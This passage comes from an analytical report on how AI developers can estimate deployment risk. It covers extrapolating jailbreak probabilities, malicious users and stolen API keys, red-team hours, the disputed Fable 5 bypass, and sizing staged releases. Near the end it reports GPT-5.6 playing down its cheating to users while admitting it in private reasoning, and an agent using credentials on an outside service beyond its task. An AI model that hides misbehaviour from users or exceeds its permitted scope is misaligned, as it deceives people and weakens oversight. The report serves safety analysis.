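4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

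The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow it too.

Suppose a test uses 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest, which marks the top 1%, has 1 in a million. If the other eight lie on the line between them, the forecast is:

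| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Every tenfold increase in queries adds 0.41 to the score. Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have shown no failures, but among 100,000 queries the developer should expect one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

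To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The remaining errors must often have been very large, because the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50.

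For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. That 34% is still high for a developer who plans to rely on a single forecast.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass. This understates the danger, since a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. The method correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed for such realistic measurements, and Angell and colleagues present their work partly as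 a way to provide them. They used estimates from 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst risks among the rest, with good results.

The straight line cannot account for a kind of query that is missing from the test. Suppose 1 query in 20,000 contains an unusual file format that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none. In that case, the fitted line would still forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries fails 1 time in 60, when about five of them would fail half the time.

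Another problem is how far the forecast must extrapolate. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, but in the example, the public holds 10,000 times as many conversations as the cohort. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but lacked the resources to check.

They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use. During a limited release, this number can rise before any user has received a harmful answer. The developer could also use each week's queries to check whether the line fitted the previous week still holds.

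### Estimates from a network's internals

All three methods need some trace of the failure in the sample, either a bad answer or a query with a measurable chance of producing one. A model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it might leave no trace. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes calculating the probability of failure from the network's structure, without finding any input that causes a failure.

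Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 features inside the network are all unusually strong at once, and each is that strong for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to establish by sampling. But the same assumption of independence misled engineers about separately written programs. If the 20 features always became strong together, the probability would be 1 in 100.

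One version of the proposal starts from a statistical description of the inputs and approximates the distribution of values in each layer of the network from that of the layer before. The last layer's distribution gives the probability of failure. The Alignment Research Center considers this version fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each value. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer, compute it again in the next layer and check that the two agree. They always do, but the layer-by-layer method treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

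*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared extrapolation with importance sampling on small language models. Their extrapolation method extended a probability distribution fitted to the model's internal values, while their version of importance sampling searched for inputs that lead to the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, though both beat plain random sampling.

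The centre then turned to simpler networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, explains the conjecture that now guides its work, which is that a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed this for one kind of network. They tracked averages, correlations and higher-order statistics through each layer without running the network on any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer.

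These untrained networks had random weights and took random numbers as inputs, whereas a chatbot's dangerous behaviour comes from what it learned in training, and its inputs come from people. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account, lists learned structure and realistic inputs as missing pieces. The centre does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure. It has opened a public contest to improve the methods for random networks.

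Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also writes in *Returning to ARC* that if the approach fails, there is a good chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. Nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works well enough to predict how often it solves a simple type of maths problem, so a developer planning a limited release now can't use this approach.

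### From bad outputs to harmed people

All of these methods estimate how often a model produces a bad output, but the harm rate also depends on what people do with the output. Nobody acts on a replayed answer, so the developer has to find out separately how often such answers lead to harm.

Suppose a simulation shows that 3 in 100,000 conversations contain dangerous advice. If each user has 30 conversations a month, about 9 in 10,000 users would receive such advice each month. If 1 in 90 of them came to serious harm, the harm rate would be 1 in 100,000 users a month, the same as in the example. A limited release to 10,000 users would produce about nine pieces of dangerous advice a month, and the developer could contact the people who received them.

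If none of the nine had come to harm, the exact version of the rule of three would put the share of such advice that leads to harm below 28%. Multiplying by 9 in 10,000 gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about 2.5 in 10,000 users a month, only slightly below the 3 in 10,000 that a month with no observed harm gives without any simulation. The number of people exposed still limits the bound, even when the rate of bad outputs is known precisely. Simulation helps more by letting a developer find the dangerous advice and fix the model before anyone receives it.

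The methods also assume that future use will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, which fails when attackers adapt to the model. Williams and colleagues tested their method only on successive versions of similar models, and they warn that this doesn't prove it would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week while one model stayed in service than it did between releases.

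A new ability breaks the assumption that past conversations resemble future ones. If a developer lets a model make payments for the first time, replaying past conversations cannot reveal how often it pays the wrong person, because none of them contain payments. Test queries written by staff or another model can fill part of the gap, but they reflect what their writers imagine people will ask for. The first real payment requests arrive in the early weeks of a limited release. The developer can then replay them, reweight the answers and extrapolate from the riskiest before admitting more users.

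## Estimate the risk from one malicious user

Replayed conversations and counts of harm-free months are a poor guide to misuse, because misuse depends on who has access. Ten thousand people can use a model for a year without misusing it because none of them wants to harm anyone, and then one new user can use it to attack dozens of organisations in a month.

### The chance that a cohort includes a malicious user

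Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen person, given access, would use the model to cause severe harm on purpose. If a developer picks n users at random, the binomial model gives

chance of at least one malicious user = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Nobody knows q, and it surely differs from one model to another. If q is 1 in 50,000, for illustration, the 10,000 users in the example include 0.2 malicious users on average, and the chance that there is at least one is 18%.

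| Users | Average number of malicious users | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 million | 20 | over 99.99% |
| 100 million | 2,000 | over 99.99% |

The arithmetic is the same as for accidents, except that one malicious user can have many victims. Suppose each attacks 17 organisations in a month, as one criminal may have done in 2025. A cohort with 0.2 attackers on average then produces 0.2 × 17 = 3.4 victims on average. If independent accidents produced the same average, the release would have a 97% chance of showing at least one victim. With misuse the chance is only 18%, because all the victims come from the releases that include an attacker, and each of those has at least 17.

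A clean month is therefore even weaker evidence about misuse than about accidents. By the rule of three, q is below 3 in 10,000 if the monitoring would have caught every malicious user. The bound on victims is 17 times higher, or 51 per 10,000 users. The developer also can't learn the multiplier from a clean release, because nobody has yet shown how much damage one person can do with the model.

Shrinking the cohort reduces the average damage in proportion, as it does for accidents, but a malicious user who gets in can do just as much damage in a small cohort as in a large one. The amount depends on how fast the attacker works and on the *response lag*, the time from the first harm until the developer cuts off access or fixes the fault. At 17 victims a month, the attacker reaches a new one about every two days, so a lag of four days means two or three victims and a lag of a month means 17.

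### One operator, many victims

The figure of 17 comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent did work that would normally take a team, including studying the victims' finances to set the ransom. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity, but only after the month's attacks had done their damage.

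More recent cases are larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. A criminal affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A developer who reviewed suspicious accounts once a week would probably have been too late to stop this.

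If each malicious user harmed 200 people instead of 17, the example's cohort would average 40 victims, but the chance of seeing any would still be 18%.

We can't estimate q from these cases, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new and doesn't publish how many attempts or users they came from. They are better evidence for the multiplier, which ranged from a handful of organisations to thousands in one supply-chain theft. But how much AI contributed to that scale is uncertain, since skilled criminals stole data in bulk before they had AI.

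### Attackers look for a way in

The formula for q treats users as random draws from the public, but attackers seek out useful tools. Criminals now buy and sell API keys, the codes that let software use a model on a customer's account. Anthropic describes groups that steal keys and sell them through brokers to fraudulent resellers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys.

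A stolen key also hides the thief, because the activity appears in the developer's records under a legitimate customer's name. Screening customers for a limited release doesn't help if somebody else is using the account of a customer who passed.

Some attackers specifically want models that are not yet public. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model. According to Anthropic, every one failed. But a different formula applies to people like this. If there are A groups seeking access and each succeeds with probability a, then

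chance that at least one gets in = 1 − (1 − a)^A

With 200 groups and a 1% chance each, this is 87%. The number of invited users, n, does not appear in the formula and matters only indirectly, because each extra person with access could leak it.

The risk of a leak depends more on the number of people with access than on the number of organisations. Suppose a developer admits 150 organisations and 50 people at each can use the model, or 7,500 people in total. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of leaking access, whether on purpose or by carelessness, the chance of at least one leak in a month is 53%.

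Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for repairing their own systems. Reports put the group at 40 companies in April, and later at about 150 organisations (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, 2026) or roughly 200 (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

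A handful of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced its release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, says one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group was still using the model two weeks after the announcement, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

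David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was bound to happen. He estimated that thousands of people across the 40 companies had access, and said each additional person made a leak more likely. He also said that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was the leak itself.

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no misuse of Mythos-class models or their public version, Claude Fable, apart from one case of *distillation* (training another model on a model's answers). That is reassuring, but the report does not give the share of misuse that the monitoring would detect. The forum group is a reason for caution, because outsiders had regular access to the most closely guarded model the company then offered, and the public learned of it from a journalist.

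### What screening costs in information

Screening is still worth doing. If checks on applicants turn away 99% of malicious people, q in the cohort falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5 million, and the chance of a malicious user among the 10,000 falls from 18% to 0.2%. But the developer then learns almost nothing about how often the public would misuse the model. If a share g of malicious applicants gets through the screening, a clean release shows only that

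q among the public < 3 / (n × g)

This is the same correction as for harms that the monitoring misses, and the two multiply.

| Share of malicious people turned away | Chance that 10,000 users include one | Upper bound on q after a clean month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.02% | 30% |

The true q in the example is 0.002%. Each tenfold improvement in screening makes the release ten times safer but also loosens the bound by a factor of ten. A developer who screens well therefore can't use the absence of misuse as evidence for a public launch, because misuse would almost certainly have been absent whether or not a public launch would be safe.

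A screened release can still provide evidence on other questions. According to TechSpot, members of the Mythos Preview group reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. This is good evidence that the model is useful to defenders, and it makes it more plausible that the model would be useful to an attacker.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 without screening users. Anyone could download each size of the model as it came out, including people who wanted to misuse it. When OpenAI published the largest version that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing. Limited monitoring probably distorted this result. A downloaded model sends no records back to its developer, so OpenAI had to look for signs of misuse in places like public forums, where careful criminals and government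 agencies would leave few traces. GPT-2 was also a weak model whose text often became incoherent. Criminals may simply have found it of little use, in which case the lack of reported misuse is poor evidence about the risk from a stronger model.

### Red-team hours as exposure

Developers can also pay people to act as attackers, a practice called red-teaming. The testers look for *jailbreaks*, ways to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A *universal* jailbreak works on nearly every question in a dangerous field, so it effectively removes the safeguards. Each hour of testing can count as one exposure, and a discovered jailbreak as the harm.

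Red-teaming supplies far more attack effort than a small cohort does. Suppose a malicious user spends 10 hours a month trying to get past the safeguards. The 10,000-user cohort contains 0.2 such people on average, so it produces 2 hours of attacks a month. At that rate, the cohort would take 125 years to match a 3,000-hour red-teaming test.

Anthropic ran such a test on its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that testers of this kind would find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

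Anthropic then invited the public to try. Over a week in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them succeeded on all eight. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that testers of a newer version of the classifiers had found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The table also includes a public contest that ended up testing the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in a slightly different form.

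| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed test, published 2025 | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| Newer classifiers, 2026 | 1,700 | 0 | 1 per 570 hours |
| Public contest, to June 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |

The later systems are probably stronger, and their limits in the last column are worse only because testers spent less time on them, so the column does not rank the safeguards.

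The jailbreak in the demo was not surprising. With the uniform prior, the chance that 3,000 hours without a jailbreak would be followed by another 3,700 was 3,001 / 6,701, or 45%, so a jailbreak was slightly more likely than not. This comparison is rough because the closed test used a prototype and different questions.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of hours from usage logs, calibrated with the testers' own reports. Their average for the closed test is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "more than 3,000" is a cautious figure. They also excluded one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, because it exploited a fault in how Anthropic had set up the system, not a weakness in the classifiers. That is reasonable when studying classifiers, but a real attacker would use the fault, so the report should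 count when judging a release. The limit then becomes about 1 per 630 hours.

A bigger problem is that the hours are not independent. In the demo, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or about 1 in 150. Testers learn what works, so the thousandth hour on an unchanged system is more dangerous than the first. Testers also vary in skill, so some hours are worth far more than others. Counting people instead of hours gives the cruder result that fewer than 3/183 of such testers, or 1 in 61, would succeed in two months.

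Testers also differ from criminals in ways that can make a test overstate or understate the risk. Anthropic points out that the demo made attacks easier than in reality. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although in normal operation it could have repaired them. But criminals may have more to gain than testers. The largest reward in the closed test was $15,000, while the 2025 extortionist's smallest ransom demand was $75,000.

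General release brings much more attack effort than any of these tests. With 100 million users and q at 1 in 50,000, there would be 2,000 malicious users. At 10 hours each, they would spend 20,000 hours a month on attacks. At the demo's rate of 1 universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would find five or six in the first month. One could be enough to do great damage, since the finder can publish it or sell it to everyone else. The remaining malicious users would then need no skill, and the developer's protection against them would depend on how quickly it finds and fixes the flaw.

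### Claude Fable 5 and a disputed bypass

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about hacking and dangerous biology and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that the public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one fairly simple task. A private contest drew 2,000 submissions,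 all unsuccessful.

Anthropic lists several reasons why these numbers are less reliable than they look. The public contest tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Participants could not automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the system blocked them. Identity checks and a short schedule kept the private contest small.

The British institute's experts also got further than the contest participants. They found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. The institute warned against using the time its experts took to measure the strength of the safeguards. Its result does suggest that contest participants achieve less in 1,000 hours than specialists do, and a determined government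 would use specialists.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

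Anthropic disputed that this mattered, saying that the vulnerabilities were already known and minor and that the bypass was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and two rival models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a product for a flaw of this size would stop nearly every new release in the industry. When another researcher said he had broken the safeguards, SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic replied that some of his examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information.

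The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming work. Anthropic says the US government's testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's technical case looks good, because a bypass that gives an attacker nothing new causes hardly any harm by itself. But the government had some reason to worry, since a method that gets harmless work past a filter may also work for harmful work, much as the British experts extended theirs from single questions to several steps.

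The suspension is also consistent with the red-team results. Thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak support an upper limit of 1 per 1,000 hours for that type, and none had come to light by the end of June. In the public contest, however, people found two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, 20,000 hours of attacks a month would produce about four in the first three days. Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but nobody had settled before the launch how serious one had to be to justify ending access.

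Anthropic has since started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. With this scale, a developer could state its red-team bound for each severity level and agree with regulators in advance which level leads to a suspension.

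### Reasons to expect less damage

Serious misuse takes many steps, each of which gives the developer a chance to notice it and ban the account. Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs detailed and reliable answers to the vast majority of the questions in a weapons project before the model makes a real difference. If a project takes 40 requests and the monitoring has an independent 10% chance of flagging each one, the chance that it flags none is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Repeated triggering of the classifiers by one user is a *precursor*, an earlier and more frequent event that points to the severe harm. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate such patterns.

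Malicious users are easier to stop in a small cohort. If a developer has 10,000 users, its staff can investigate every account that repeatedly triggers the safeguards and cut it off within hours. With 100 million users, they have to leave most of this work to software.

The 1.5% calculation assumes that the monitoring gets 40 independent chances to catch the attacker, but a universal jailbreak that gets past it on the first request will probably get past it on the other 39. Attackers can also spread a project over several accounts, or keep spare accounts in case they are banned. One of the groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used bots to open verified accounts on other companies' services and kept them for later. The extortionist of 2025 and the activist of 2026 both lost their access, but only after about a month of attacks.

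Critics also argue that restricted models add little to what attackers already have. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real. The disputed bypass of Fable 5 supports their argument, because much weaker models could do the same work. But the unrestricted model may still help attackers. When Anthropic tested whether models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9%. The British institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them.

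The right quantity to estimate is the extra harm from the release, as with harms that also happen without AI. If a criminal could have reached 12 organisations with public tools and reached 17 with the new model, the extra harm is 5 organisations. The extra harm shrinks as public models improve, so a limited release that only delays an attacker's access by six months can still prevent harm if defenders use that time.

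### Deciding when q is unknown

Neither a screened cohort nor a red team can measure q, so developers have to decide some cases by judgement. Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, gives one rule for doing this. Because Claude usually can't tell who is asking, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the help to harm others. It can help with others even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large.

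The reasoning amounts to a comparison of averages. If an honest user gains b from an answer and a malicious one causes harm H with it, answering does more good than harm only when

(1 − q) × b > q × H

When q is small, this means H must be less than about b/q. If one user in a thousand is malicious, the developer should refuse when the harm is more than a thousand times the benefit to one honest user. If one in a million is malicious, the threshold is a million times that benefit.

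In this rule, q is the share of malicious people among those who send the request, which can be far higher than their share of all users. Suppose 1 user in 50,000 is malicious, and 1 user in 10,000 ever asks a particular question about making a toxin. If every malicious user asks it, 20% of the people asking are malicious. Users therefore deserve more suspicion than average when they make a request that almost nobody has an innocent reason to make.

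A limited release can help estimate the risk from malicious users at the first of the constitution's two rates, one in a thousand, but not at the second, one in a million. If one user in a thousand is malicious, a release to 10,000 unscreened users will include ten malicious users on average, and the chance that it includes none is less than 1 in 10,000. If one in a million is malicious, the chance of including any is 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 3 million unscreened users, and no developer should run that test if the possible harm is bad enough to justify refusing requests when only one user in a million is malicious.

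## Choose the cohort size and the pace of expansion

A developer planning a staged release must choose how many people to admit first, how long to wait, and how fast to admit the rest. Nobody knows the harm rate at that point, but some results hold whatever the rate is.

### What detection costs

The average number of harms in a release is n × p. If the monitoring notices a share s of them (its sensitivity), the detection power is

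1 − e^(−nps)

Enlarging the cohort raises both the chance of detecting a harm and the expected number of harms. Let n be the number of users, p the probability that a user is harmed, and s the probability that monitoring detects a given harm. For 95% power, n × p × s must be about 3, so the release causes about 3/s harms on average, whatever the harm rate. With perfect monitoring, that is three harms, whether the cohort is sized to detect a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

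| Detection power | Average harms with perfect monitoring | Average harms if the monitoring notices 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 95% | 3 | 15 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 23 |

These figures assume that the release runs to its planned end even if the monitoring detects a harm. A developer can reduce the expected number of harms by cutting off access at the first one detected. If the monitoring has sensitivity s, this is harm number 1/s on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. By the time access is cut off, one harm has occurred if monitoring is perfect, or five on average if its sensitivity is 20%.

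Cohort size does not affect this average. In the example, the first accident comes after an average of 100,000 user-months, or ten months with 10,000 users and three days with a million. Either way, one person suffers the accident before the developer learns of the fault.

If the release also has a planned end, the average number of harms is the detection power divided by s. A month with 10,000 users has 9.5% power and leads to 0.095 harms on average. With perfect monitoring and an instant response, the average number of harms per unit of detection power is therefore the same in a small cohort as in a large one. The reason to prefer a small cohort is that real responses take time.

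### Harms during the response lag

If N users have access and the response lag is L months, the average number of harms after the first is N × p × L. A lag of three days is a tenth of a month, so in the example:

| Users with access | Average wait for the first accident | Further accidents during a three-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 months | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 3 days | 1 |
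| 10 million | 7 hours | 10 |
| 100 million | 43 minutes | 100 |

Exposure limits prevent accidents mainly in the case shown in the last column. At full scale, the fault causes about 101 accidents, 100 of them after the first has revealed it.

With fewer than a million users, the lag adds on average less than one accident to the one that reveals the fault, so shrinking the cohort further slows discovery and prevents little harm. This break-even size is 1/(p × L), where p is the harm rate, which the developer doesn't know, and L is the lag. For a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 a month, the break-even size is only 10,000 users.

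Shortening the lag reduces further accidents just as shrinking the cohort does. If the developer could cut off access in three hours instead of three days, the 100 further accidents at full scale would fall to about four. OpenAI took about four days to restore the old GPT-4o after the sycophantic update had reached everyone.

Much of the lag is organisational. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events trigger a restriction and who can order it, and suggest a dedicated team modelled on the security centres that monitor company networks around the clock. Customers also need a fallback, and their contracts need to allow the developer to restrict the service. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer learns from journalists that agents running on its model are destabilising a small country, and brings back an hourly limit on prompts for everyone except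 pre-approved customers such as emergency services. Staff can probably agree on a partial measure like this sooner than on a complete shutdown.

O'Brien and colleagues also list reasons a company might hesitate, including lost revenue, legal risk and competitors who carry on. These pressures presumably grow with the number of customers. If so, the lag gets longer as the release expands, so the harms during it grow faster than the number of users.

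When a harm develops slowly, the lag is long however quickly the staff act. If the accident took six months to become visible, about 6,000 people among 100 million users would already be on course for it when the first case appeared. In a cohort of 10,000, the expected number would be 0.6. The smaller cohort also limits a fault that affects everyone on the same day, such as the faulty software update described earlier, to at most 10,000 users.

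### When one event is too many

Exposure limits work well for harms that are bounded and would otherwise repeat. Losing a clinic's records is bad, but the developer can learn from the first loss how to prevent many others.

Limited releases are a poor way to detect harms when a single event is intolerable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three cyberattacks as potentially catastrophic: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banks. Suppose an event like this has a 1 in a million chance of occurring per user-month. In a month with 10,000 users, there is a 1% chance that it happens, so the chance of detecting it by observation is at most 1%. A 50% chance of detecting it would mean accepting at least a 50% chance of the catastrophe.

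A small cohort still makes the event less likely while the limit lasts. But a harm-free month hardly changes the estimate of what will happen at scale, so the full risk returns when the developer lifts the limit. The delay helps only if people use it, for example if defenders repair their systems or researchers find other evidence about the danger. Some capabilities may need a limit with no planned end. When OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public, it kept the most sensitive biological and hacking capabilities for vetted users.

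### Precursors

For intolerable harms, the evidence has to come from precursors, such as near misses. If the harm occurs at rate p per exposure and a precursor occurs k times as often, a cohort needs only 3/(k × p) exposures for a 95% chance of showing at least one precursor, provided the monitoring notices them all. If none appears in n exposures, then with 95% confidence the precursor rate is below 3/n and the harm rate is below 3/(k × n).

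In the example, the precursor might be an agent that starts to delete a clinic's records and is stopped by an employee in time:

| k | Cohort for a 95% chance of seeing a precursor in a month | Average severe accidents in that cohort | Upper bound on accidents per month after general release, if 10,000 users show no precursor in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 |
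| 100 | 3,000 | 0.03 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.003 | 30 |

With a k of 100, the developer needs a hundredth of the users and puts a hundredth as many people in danger.

But k is usually unknown and can't be determined from the release itself. Suppose 10,000 users produce 100 near misses in a month and no accidents. By the rule of three, fewer than 3% of near misses become accidents, so k is at least 33. The near-miss rate is 1 in 100, and 3% of that is 3 in 10,000, the same bound the developer would have had without counting near misses.

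An earlier model's record helps estimate k only if it includes severe cases. If that model caused 100 near misses and one accident, the best estimate of k is 100, but the 95% interval is about 18 to 4,000. A cautious planner would use 18, which raises the cohort size from 3,000 to about 17,000. The estimate also applies to the new model only if its ratio of near misses to accidents is the same as the old model's.

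Industrial safety has long used such ratios. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Later researchers found that the ratio varied and that severe accidents often had different causes from minor ones. BP had treated improving injury rates at its US refineries as a sign that it was managing the danger of fires and explosions well, but counting injuries such as slips on stairs gives no information about the risk of overfilling a tower with fuel. In 2005 an overfilled tower led to an explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 people, and an independent panel later concluded that the injury rates had misled the company.

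A useful precursor therefore has to be a step toward the severe harm. For agents, going beyond what the user asked for is a reasonable candidate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 did this more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model an impossible task in a test, the model used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. Nobody reported any damage, but an agent with more powerful credentials could do real harm in the same way.

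Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their agents misbehaved. When incidents are this numerous, a fairly small cohort can show whether a new model misbehaves more often than the last one. We don't need to know k to make this comparison, as long as k is similar for both models.

Even this weaker assumption can fail if the new model is better at hiding the precursor. The institute found that GPT-5.6 often played down its cheating in messages to users while describing it as cheating in its private reasoning. Monitors given only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors given its reasoning. If a developer counts only the precursors that users report, the count could fall while the danger stays the same.

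### An expansion schedule

The rule of three also limits how fast a cautious developer can expand. After n user-months without a harm, the bound of 3/n allows up to 3m/n harms on average in the next m user-months. That figure stays at one or less only if m is at most n/3.

Total exposure can then grow by only a third per stage. Going from 1,000 user-months to 100 million takes about 40 stages, because (4/3)^40 is about 100,000. If each stage lasts ten days, n users produce n/3 user-months per stage, so the number of users can equal the number of harm-free user-months so far. The number of users then grows by a third per stage, and going from 1,000 users to 100 million takes about 400 days.

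Faster schedules allow more harm per stage:

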